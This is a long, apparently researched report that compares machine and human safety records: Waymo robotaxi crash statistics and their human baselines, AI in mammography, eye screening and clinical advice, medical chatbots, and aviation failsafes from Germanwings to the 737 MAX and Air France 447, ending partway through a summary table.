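The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on only three crashes. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The figure for all injuries is more precise because it is based on many more crashes.

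Waymo's cars avoid some kinds of crash much better than others. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with an expected 404. But they had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, and these now make up nearly half of their injury crashes.

### How Waymo estimates human crashes

Robotaxi companies have to report even fairly minor crashes to NHTSA, while human drivers often report nothing. Waymo therefore has to adjust the human figures before it can compare the two. It builds its human baseline in three steps:

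1. It takes police-reported crashes and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because crash rates are usually higher in dense city centres.
3. It raises the number of injury crashes to allow for those that nobody reported to the police.

The third step relies on an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo therefore assumes that 100 happened for every 68 in police records. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not apply the correction to serious crashes or to crashes that set off an airbag.

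The comparison also has to count vehicles in the same way. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts crashes per mile for its own cars, so the human figure must also count every car involved. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting each human crash only once makes robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous as they are compared with human drivers.

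Waymo cannot adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day because official mileage figures are annual averages. This matters because crash rates are generally higher late at night. Also, none of Waymo's cities gets much snow.

### A comparison by insurers' researchers

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) left the human figures uncorrected and instead removed minor crashes from the robotaxi figures. They read reports of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would or might have told the police about only 22% of them.

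Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Allowing for chance, the reduction was between 60% and 75%. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, based on 14 crashes.

If many people fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would report, the human crash rate is too low and Waymo's real advantage is larger. However, the study was not completely independent. The researchers made their own judgments, but Waymo supplied the mileage and the companies that operated the cars supplied the crash descriptions.

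Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, or 4% according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). But Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there and had two crashes, while human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With one crash instead of two, its rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and, using its own method, reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

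The table compares the two human baselines on injury crashes per million miles, with Waymo's correction for unreported crashes removed.

| City | Waymo's human baseline, uncorrected | IIHS's human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The IIHS and Waymo baselines for human drivers almost agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high. This is probably because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gave most weight to the crowded districts where its taxis work. Waymo's choice seems fairer, because a human taxi driver would work in those districts too. But if Waymo used IIHS's rate for San Francisco and kept its correction for unreported crashes, its overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 71%.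 If it also dropped the correction, the reduction would be about 57%.

Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than the average driver even on the least favourable of these assumptions, but the exact percentage is much less certain than the company's headline suggests.

### Empty cars, new cars and careful drivers

A human-driven car always has someone in it who could get hurt, but a robotaxi often travels empty. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their sample had no occupants. If crashes with empty cars had hurt people as often as those with occupied cars, the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74% instead of 81%.

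*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated the same effect across all American robotaxi companies. Someone was hurt in 28% of fairly severe crashes involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, their share rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen as much as injury crashes have. That is good evidence that its cars really crash less. Empty cars also spare people from injury, though they add to traffic without taking anyone anywhere.

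Waymo's cars are also newer than most, so equipment such as automatic braking could explain some of the difference. Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re tested this using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall. It had 86% and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

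Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, though that difference could be chance. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did. The data do not show the problem Koopman and Widen imagined, in which robotaxis brake so unpredictably that other drivers keep running into them.

Neither Waymo nor IIHS compared the cars with careful drivers, the standard in European and British law. Nobody knows how many miles people drive while drunk, tired or distracted, so it is hard to work out a crash rate for everyone else. To match Waymo's published rate, careful drivers would need fewer than a fifth as many injury crashes as the average driver. That seems a lot to expect, but nobody has measured how often careful drivers crash.

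Professional drivers would be another useful baseline. Researchers at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans published such a comparison for New York in July 2026, but they later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). The retracted analysis had found that Waymo's cars had serious crashes 1.5 times as often as the city's taxis and ride-hailing cars, but about a third as many injury crashes as its professional drivers, so neither figure is reliable evidence about Waymo's safety.

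Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data don't count uninvolved vehicles. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a driver on a freeway who tried to go around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison excludes this crash because it happened on a freeway, and would exclude a similar crash on another road if nothing touched the Waymo. Human drivers also cause crashes in which nothing touches their own cars, so it isn't clear whether leaving out such crashes favours Waymo or human drivers.

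### What is still unknown about robotaxis

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison of deaths, because it has not driven far enough to show a difference. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman estimated that Waymo would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to match the average American driver, and called the company's claims to be saving lives "hype". At the time, Waymo gave only 50,000 paid rides a week.

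Waymo's cars have since been in fatal crashes. City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?* reports two in 220 million miles, and neither victim was riding in the Waymo. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, which would mean about five over that distance. Chance could explain the difference.

Koopman's criticism is therefore correct about deaths, but it does not undermine the results for injuries. The same distinction helps with a dispute in the press. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argued that the question is open and that there are better ways to make roads safer. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that Waymo's cars put people in danger 80% to 90% less often on many measures. For injuries on city streets,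 The Argument has the better case. Zipper could still be right that there are better ways to prevent crashes, because a city can build safer junctions whether or not it allows robotaxis.

Koopman also expects the public to compare robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time rather than by averages, especially when children are involved. Federal investigators are already examining a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. Waymo's statistics cannot show whether the car behaved as a careful driver would have in that crash.

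Much less is known about other companies. Teoh and colleagues judged that 50 of Cruise's crashes and 10 of Zoox's were serious enough to report, but without full mileage figures they could not calculate either company's crash rate. The journalist Fred Lambert estimates that Tesla's robotaxis, even with a safety monitor on board, have about three times the crash rate of human drivers. Such an estimate can be unfair if it counts minor bumps that people would never report, but there is no comparable evidence that Tesla's robotaxis are safer than people.

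Jang compared only the types of crash, which doesn't require mileage data. Across all companies, single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turned across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. In rear-end crashes, automated cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. These results suggest that other companies' cars may share some of Waymo's strengths. But Waymo's cars dominate the data, and a company's cars could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still crash too often.

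### Breast screening

Sweden's MASAI trial, the largest randomised trial of AI in cancer screening, compared two ways of organising doctors' work. Two doctors read the mammograms of about half of the 106,000 women. For the others, Transpara, the program from the German study, first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two doctors then read those that scored 10 and one doctor read the rest, in both cases with the program's results to help them.

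Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026.

| Result | With AI support | Two doctors without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

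MASAI mainly tested whether AI support would leave more cancers to appear between screenings, since those are the ones that screening failed to catch in time. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the result is compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial therefore shows that AI support was not much worse than a second doctor on this measure, but not that it was better.

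The increase in cancers found at screening is statistically stronger but harder to interpret. Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although two randomly chosen groups of similar size should have about the same number, apart from chance differences. Some of the 65 additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, so finding them early may have helped. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment.

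The clearest benefit in the MASAI trial was a 44% drop in doctors' workload. That could matter for safety in countries short of radiologists, where patients may otherwise face a long wait or have their scans read by only one radiologist. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years.

The evidence on software that reads mammograms by itself is weaker, because Kelly and colleagues mostly ran Google's program on stored scans, where its answers could not affect any patient.

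In one medical trial that did count deaths, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested software in Taiwan that examined patients' heart tracings and alerted doctors to those at high risk of dying. Among about 16,000 patients, 3.6% died within 90 days when their doctors received alerts, compared with 4.3% when their doctors did not. The software and the doctors achieved this together, since the software could not treat anyone. The software also screened every tracing for a risk of death, which doctors do not usually do.

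### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, at the back of the eye, and cause blindness if nobody notices in time. In 2018, the FDA authorised a program called IDx-DR to detect this damage from photographs without a doctor interpreting them. A clinic assistant takes the photographs, and the program determines whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist.

Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR, an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease, on 819 people with diabetes at American primary care clinics. It detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others, above the thresholds of 85% and 82.5% set in advance. These figures measure agreement with experts at a specialist reading centre, who used more detailed images. The trial did not measure blindness, and no doctor examined the same patients for comparison.

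Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) used Google's software to screen about 7,650 patients for sight-threatening eye disease in Thailand's national screening programme. The software detected 91% of cases, while retina specialists looking at the eye photographs detected 85%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. The difference in detection may be partly due to chance.

Lim and colleagues (2023) reported a much larger gap. A program called EyeArt detected 96% of eyes with more than mild disease, while ophthalmologists who examined the patients in person detected only 28%. But the researchers scored both against experts' grades of photographs, which favours a program that also grades photographs. The doctors also raised almost no false alarms, while the program wrongly flagged about 12% of the healthier eyes. Three of the researchers worked for the company that makes EyeArt.

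The strongest argument for AI eye examinations may be that patients get them. In an American trial by Wolf and colleagues (2024), 164 young people with diabetes either had an AI eye examination during an ordinary clinic visit or received a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the first group was examined, compared with 22% of the second. If results are what matter, the AI should be compared with the care these patients would otherwise get, which is often no examination.

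### An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has less training than a doctor. In 2025, Penda and OpenAI reported a study of AI Consult, a program built on one of OpenAI's language models. The program read the clinician's notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, depending on how serious a problem it detected. The clinician decided whether to act on the signal.

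The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and the researchers randomly chose which clinicians would have the AI Consult program. Independent doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 visits and judged that clinicians with the program made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

Experts judged these to be errors from reading notes. Because AI Consult also prompted clinicians to record missing information, some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. When staff contacted patients about a week later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers found no case where the program's advice actively caused harm, but the study was too small to compare deaths. OpenAI also had an interest in a good result.

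Abaluck and colleagues (2025) had health workers at two Nigerian clinics write a plan for each patient and then revise it after getting advice from a language model. Doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans. But doctors who examined the same patients at the clinic saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests showed no significant increase in detection of the conditions tested, such as malaria and anaemia. Experts who judge a machine by its written work can therefore overestimate how much it helps patients.

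### Chatbots and patients

Trials in which patients talk to a language model are still rare, and those with the best results measured something other than health. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial of about 2,000 people in which a chatbot interviewed patients before a consultation, and consultations became 29% shorter. Patients and doctors benefited from the saved time, but the researchers did not test whether patients recovered faster or avoided harm.

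In 2026, researchers from Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had 100 real patients describe their symptoms to an experimental chatbot called AMIE before seeing a doctor. A supervising doctor watched each conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. Reviewers who did not know which was which rated AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses about as highly as the doctors', but considered the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate of dangerous incidents could still be as high as 3% after 100 conversations without one. The study had no group of patients treated by AMIE alone.

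Ordinary people may get much less from a chatbot than researchers do. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked what was wrong and where they should seek help. When the researchers entered the scenarios directly, the language models identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models identified one in less than 35%, no better than people who used any source they liked. Those using the models often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several.

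Two participants in that study described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A real patient who followed the second instruction could have died. Because the participants were acting out scenarios, the study measured agreement with doctors' answers, not injuries.

Tests that did not directly involve patients have also found dangerous advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave invented cases to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, and found that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in about half of the emergencies. NOHARM, a benchmark released in late 2025, tested 31 models on 100 real questions that family doctors had sent to specialists. Depending on the model, up to 22% of the answers could have led to severe harm, usually because the model failed to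 recommend something the patient needed. Yet the best models gave safer answers than the general doctors who took the same test.

Bloom's question about whether a chatbot does less harm than the alternative remains open. None of these studies followed patients who relied on a chatbot and compared their health with that of patients who saw a doctor.

### Where machines have done better

The case for a machine's superiority is strong only for Waymo, and only against the average driver. The other results support narrower claims.

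| Work and conditions | Compared with | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's cars on non-freeway roads in five US cities with little snow | Average local driver | Fewer injuries; no clear result for deaths |
| The same cars on the same roads | Careful or professional driver | Probably fewer injuries, but no reliable comparison |
| Software checking photographs for diabetic eye disease | Specialists | Similar or better agreement with expert graders; no data on blindness |
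| Software and one or two doctors reading Swedish mammograms | Two doctors | More cancers found with less work; no clear reduction in missed cancers |
| AI adviser in Nairobi clinics | The same kind of clinician without it | Fewer errors according to reviewers; no clear difference in recovery |
| Chatbot advising patients without a doctor | A doctor, or no advice | No reliable comparison of patients' health |

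Even Waymo's result reflects some human help, since its cars can request information from remote staff in unusual situations. The result also applies only to the conditions in which the cars have driven. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars use only city roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo has begun driving on freeways but has not yet driven enough miles there for a comparison, and its record in Phoenix is weak evidence of how its cars would perform in a Chicago winter.

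## How human and machine failsafes have performed in aircraft

Airliners have both human and machine failsafes. Each pilot can catch the other's mistakes, and on many aircraft a computer can stop either of them from stalling the plane. Investigators publish detailed reports on serious accidents, often explaining why a failsafe worked, why it didn't, or how it caused the accident.

### How two pilots check each other

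One pilot flies the aircraft, usually through the autopilot, while the other monitors the instruments, talks to air traffic control and reads out checklists. When a controller tells them to climb to 35,000 feet, one pilot repeats the instruction, the other enters the height, and both confirm the figure on the display. Before shutting down an engine, they are supposed to agree on which one has failed, but crews sometimes skip this step. In 2015, a TransAsia captain in Taiwan cut the power to his working engine after the other one lost thrust, and 43 people died.

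A pilot flying alone has to check their own work. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) point out in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* that the same person can then cause both an error and the failure to notice it.

A second pilot can also take over if the first collapses. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite American accident data from 1980 to 1989. Pilots on scheduled airline flights became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. In charter and similar flying, 32 incapacitations led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Accident records may leave out lone pilots who fell ill and recovered in time, so these figures probably exaggerate the danger of flying alone. The 51 safe recoveries are also too few to confirm the 1% rule's assumption that a second pilot fails to take over only once in 100 times. By the 3/*n* rule,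 the true failure rate could be nearly 6%.

There is less evidence about how much a second pilot helps when both are healthy. For more than 40 years, the FAA let some pilots fly certain Cessna Citation business jets alone, although the aircraft required two pilots. It ended the exemptions in September 2026, citing safety concerns and widespread breaches of the conditions, according to its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026). AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* reports that these jets had about twice the accident rate of similar Citations approved for one pilot. But both groups flew with one pilot, so the comparison doesn't show how much a second would have helped. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) adds that the FAA counted accidents per aircraft instead of per hour flown, and that industry groups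 have asked it to release the data.

### Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain knocked, shouted and tried to break down the door. About 10 minutes later, the Airbus A320 hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

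Airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors after the hijackings of 11 September 2001. Crew members outside could open the door with an emergency code if both pilots collapsed. But a hijacker could force a flight attendant to reveal the code, so a pilot inside could use a switch to disable it for several minutes. The designers assumed the danger would come from outside the cockpit.

Medical checks did not stop Lubitz either. He had suffered from severe depression years earlier, and a doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis two weeks before the crash. Neither Lubitz nor his doctors told the airline or the aviation authority. French investigators pointed to his fear of losing his licence and to uncertainty about when German doctors could break patient confidentiality.

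Three days after the crash, EASA recommended that airlines always keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit. When one pilot left, a flight attendant would usually come in. US airlines already did this. In 2016, EASA relaxed its advice and let airlines decide after assessing the risks. Germanwings' parent company, Lufthansa, dropped the rule in 2017.

Critics of the two-person cockpit rule argued that swapping people kept the door open for longer, which could help a hijacker. A flight attendant might also be unable to tell what a pilot was doing, or to stop it. But an attendant in Lubitz's cockpit might have opened the door for the captain. Deliberate crashes are too rare for accident figures to show which policy is safer.

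### Can one pilot fly the cruise alone?

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly for long stretches at cruising altitude while the other sleeps, which could reduce the number of pilots on long flights. EASA commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The study tested the idea in two flight simulators and finished in June 2025.

In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) put nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. Each crew flew two scenarios, one with a sick passenger and one in which two hydraulic systems failed over the Atlantic. The captain left the cockpit and the first officer flew alone, but could call the captain back. A returning captain was supposed to wait until 15 minutes after the call before helping, because people think less clearly just after waking up.

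In the scenario with the sick passenger, one first officer decided to divert to Lisbon. He had not realised that a runway closure would force him to land with a strong tailwind, and severe winds later closed the airport completely. He noticed the mistake himself while explaining his plan to the captain, and they chose another airport. A second pilot can therefore help without spotting the error, because explaining a decision may be enough for the first pilot to notice it.

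First officers started a diversion before the captain was back on duty in eight of the 18 flights, and crews later changed four of those decisions. Another lone pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first hydraulic failure, but an alarm alerted him and he quickly switched it back on. One first officer kept flying towards Iceland while waiting to decide with the captain, which took the aircraft further from airports in Britain.

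The lone pilots did well at tasks with clear instructions. All of them followed the checklist for the hydraulic failures correctly, and most captains said the displays helped them catch up quickly when they returned. But three of the nine rated their mental workload at least eight out of 10, and several pilots thought the work would be much harder in an older aircraft with less automation. The captains had not actually slept, which may have made it easier for them to rejoin the flight.

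*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes a test of pilots who did sleep. Five crews flew an A320 simulator early in the morning, with the captain flying and the first officer resting in the cockpit. For three crews, the researchers closed the destination airport after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the planned rest of two and a half hours and faced the same fire about 40 minutes afterwards.

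| Step after the fire warning | Average time, first officer just woken | Average time, first officer awake for about an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the engine to idle | 0.5 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| Press the fire button | 1.0 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| Release the first extinguisher | 1.2 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| Release the second extinguisher | 2.0 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Clear the warning | 6.1 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

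Crews fought the engine fire about as quickly when the first officer had been woken suddenly. Only the last step, which wasn't urgent, took much longer. But one first officer did not feel fit to act, so his captain had to do both jobs. Earlier research also suggests that sudden waking harms accuracy more than speed, and fighting an engine fire mostly means following a checklist.

The captain flying alone may be the bigger problem. Four of the five reported high fatigue, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The early start and a ban on coffee and food during the test may have caused some of this. Fischer and colleagues had no group with two pilots awake throughout, so they could not tell how much flying alone added to the fatigue.

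If the only pilot awake collapses, a machine has to detect it. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, cite a 1971 study in which pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice when a colleague feigned subtle incapacitation. They found no detection equipment that could match a human colleague. Sunglasses or poor light, for example, may interfere with a camera that monitors the pilot's eyes. A system that monitors for unusual pilot actions may get little information during cruise, when a healthy pilot can go a long time without touching the controls. Flight attendants could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but cargo aircraft often have no flight attendants.

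Waking the resting pilot may also take too long. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can think clearly for only about 15 to 30 seconds. The sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the danger and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

Zon and Roelen concluded that equal safety could not currently be demonstrated. Manufacturers had told them that new systems would support the lone pilot, but had not given them the details needed to judge those systems. EASA accepted that the researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate equal safety with current cockpits.

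This does not prove that flying with one pilot at cruising height is more dangerous, because the experiments were too small to measure rare accidents and some of their results were encouraging. But the burden of evidence lies with those who want to remove the second pilot, and they have not met it. EASA plans to have airlines use new monitoring and support systems with two pilots first, to gather evidence while keeping the existing failsafe. It does not expect to decide on flights with fewer pilots until the end of the decade, according to FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit*.

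### Limits on what a pilot can command

A wing stalls, or loses much of its lift, if it meets the air at too steep an angle. On the A320 and later Airbus airliners, computers normally prevent this. If a pilot pulls the control stick all the way back, the computers raise the nose only as far as they safely can without stalling the wing. They also stop the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees or turning so sharply that the forces could damage the aircraft. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can therefore get the steepest safe climb without judging where the limit is.

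These limits helped in January 2009, when birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 just after take-off from New York. The captain started a small auxiliary power unit, which kept the A320's stall protection working while he glided to the Hudson River. The protection made it much less likely that he would stall the aircraft, but the safe landing also depended on his decision to use the river. All 155 people on board survived.

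Boeing has traditionally let pilots exceed similar limits by pulling or pushing harder. This can matter in an emergency the designers did not foresee. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 recovered from a dive over the Pacific with a pull-up of about 5g, or five times the force of gravity. The pull-up damaged the aircraft, but the crew landed safely. A fixed limit of 2.5g would have slowed the recovery, although automatic protections might have prevented the dive.

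A limit can cause harm if a computer applies it at the wrong time. In October 2008, a faulty unit on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, sent false readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight computers were supposed to reject such readings by comparing three sources, but a flaw in the software let some through. The computers twice pitched the aircraft down sharply, throwing people against the ceiling and injuring more than 100. The pilots regained control and landed in Western Australia.

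The A320's limits could not have stopped Lubitz, because he flew into the mountain at a normal speed and a fairly gentle angle. The cockpit's ground-proximity alarm sounded before the crash but could only warn the pilot.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Since 2014, the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with a system that takes over if a pilot is about to hit the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If only an immediate pull-up will prevent a crash, the system rolls the wings level, climbs at about 5g, and then returns control to the pilot.

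In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn, and his F-16 dived at more than 600 knots. His instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at him to recover. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) began pulling the aircraft up before the student regained consciousness. A warning would not have been enough, because he could not have heard it.

By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than 10 pilots. This is strong evidence that it works in real emergencies, but the number of saves does not measure how often it failed to act or acted unnecessarily. In a few cases, the pilot might have recovered without it.

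The engineers who designed Auto GCAS set three priorities, in order: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and avoid collisions. Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose and would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them, so Auto GCAS intervenes only at nearly the last moment.

A similar system on the Germanwings aircraft might have prevented the crash, but only if Lubitz could not turn it off. An override that lets pilots protect passengers from a faulty computer can also let a murderous pilot disable a working one. Designers therefore have to decide which danger is greater. Results from a fighter with one pilot and an ejection seat are of little help in deciding this for an airliner.

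### Emergency automatic landing

Many airliners have been able to land automatically for decades, but the pilots normally have to choose the runway and prepare the aircraft. Emergency systems for small aircraft can do all of this without a pilot. In 2020, the FAA approved the first, Garmin's Autoland, for a six-seat Piper. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can engage by itself. It chooses an airport based on factors such as weather, fuel and runway length, reports its actions to air traffic control, then lands and stops the aircraft.

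Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, Autoland engaged automatically, and the aircraft landed safely near Denver. Its automated radio messages reported an incapacitated pilot, but the operator later said both pilots were alert and had chosen to leave the system in control.

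This landing shows that Autoland can complete an emergency flight outside testing. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if the only pilot collapsed, because two capable people were ready to intervene. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck note that how such systems determine that a pilot can no longer fly is unclear. On an airliner, the system would have to detect incapacitation reliably and manage a much larger and more complex aircraft, sometimes after other equipment had failed.

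### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

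On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, the automated flight-control software relying on that sensor, pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to raise it. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The human failsafe had worked the night before, when a different crew survived the same fault in the same aircraft. They switched off the electric motor that MCAS used to move the tail, reportedly at the suggestion of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and finished the flight. But they did not record everything that had happened, so the engineers and the next crew did not know how serious the problem was.

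Boeing and the FAA then reminded pilots how to switch off the motor. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The pilots switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail enough by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

No single failure should be able to destroy an airliner. In its safety analysis, Boeing had not treated a false MCAS activation as catastrophic because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the faulty sensor also set off several other warnings at the same time. In effect, Boeing relied on the crew as a failsafe without checking that an ordinary crew could do the job in those conditions.

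The redesigned MCAS compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate if they differ too much. It normally activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris while its captain rested outside the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. The aircraft had three, but they were all the same model and exposed to the same ice. Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the computers stopped protecting the aircraft from a stall.

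The aircraft was still flying normally. The two co-pilots could have kept it level, but the one flying pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot switched off and could not work out what was happening. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

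The stall warning may have added to the confusion. The computers silenced it when the measured speed fell so low that they treated the readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

The pilots had not practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. As Bainbridge had warned in 1983, the automatic system left them with a task they rarely performed, just when it was hardest. However, French investigators also studied 13 earlier flights on which speed readings had failed in a similar way, and all those crews kept control. Handing the aircraft back to the pilots usually worked as a failsafe, but it depended on skills that airlines had not ensured every crew had.

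The accident also matters for plans to let one pilot fly alone at cruising altitude. Air France 447 had two pilots in the cockpit, and the return of a third did not save it, because another person helps only if someone understands the problem in time.

### United 232

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart on the way from Denver to Chicago. Inspectors had missed a crack in one of the engine's discs. The plane, a McDonnell Douglas DC-10, had three separate hydraulic systems to move its flight controls, but all three had lines in the tail, where fragments of the engine cut them. The crew had no procedure for losing all three systems because the manufacturer had thought this so unlikely.

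The pilots found they could steer a little by changing the power of the two remaining engines. More power on one side turned the aircraft, and more on both raised the nose. Dennis Fitch, a DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger, came to the cockpit and worked the throttles while the others flew, talked to controllers and prepared to land. About 45 minutes after the engine failed, they reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa. The aircraft broke up on landing and 112 people died, but 184 survived.

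After other pilots tried to repeat the landing in a simulator, investigators concluded that nobody could reliably land a DC-10 in that condition, even with training. The crew succeeded partly by luck, but they used the engines in a way that no automatic system on the aircraft could.

Engineers learned from the crew, and NASA wrote software that steers an aircraft using only its engines. In 1995, the software landed a McDonnell Douglas MD-11 this way. People had to improvise the solution first, but the software could then make the many small adjustments more precisely than a pilot.

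### What failed and what caught it

| Case | What went wrong | Failsafe that failed | What prevented or reduced harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germanwings 9525 | Pilot intended to crash | Medical checks and the other pilot, whom the door kept out | Nothing |
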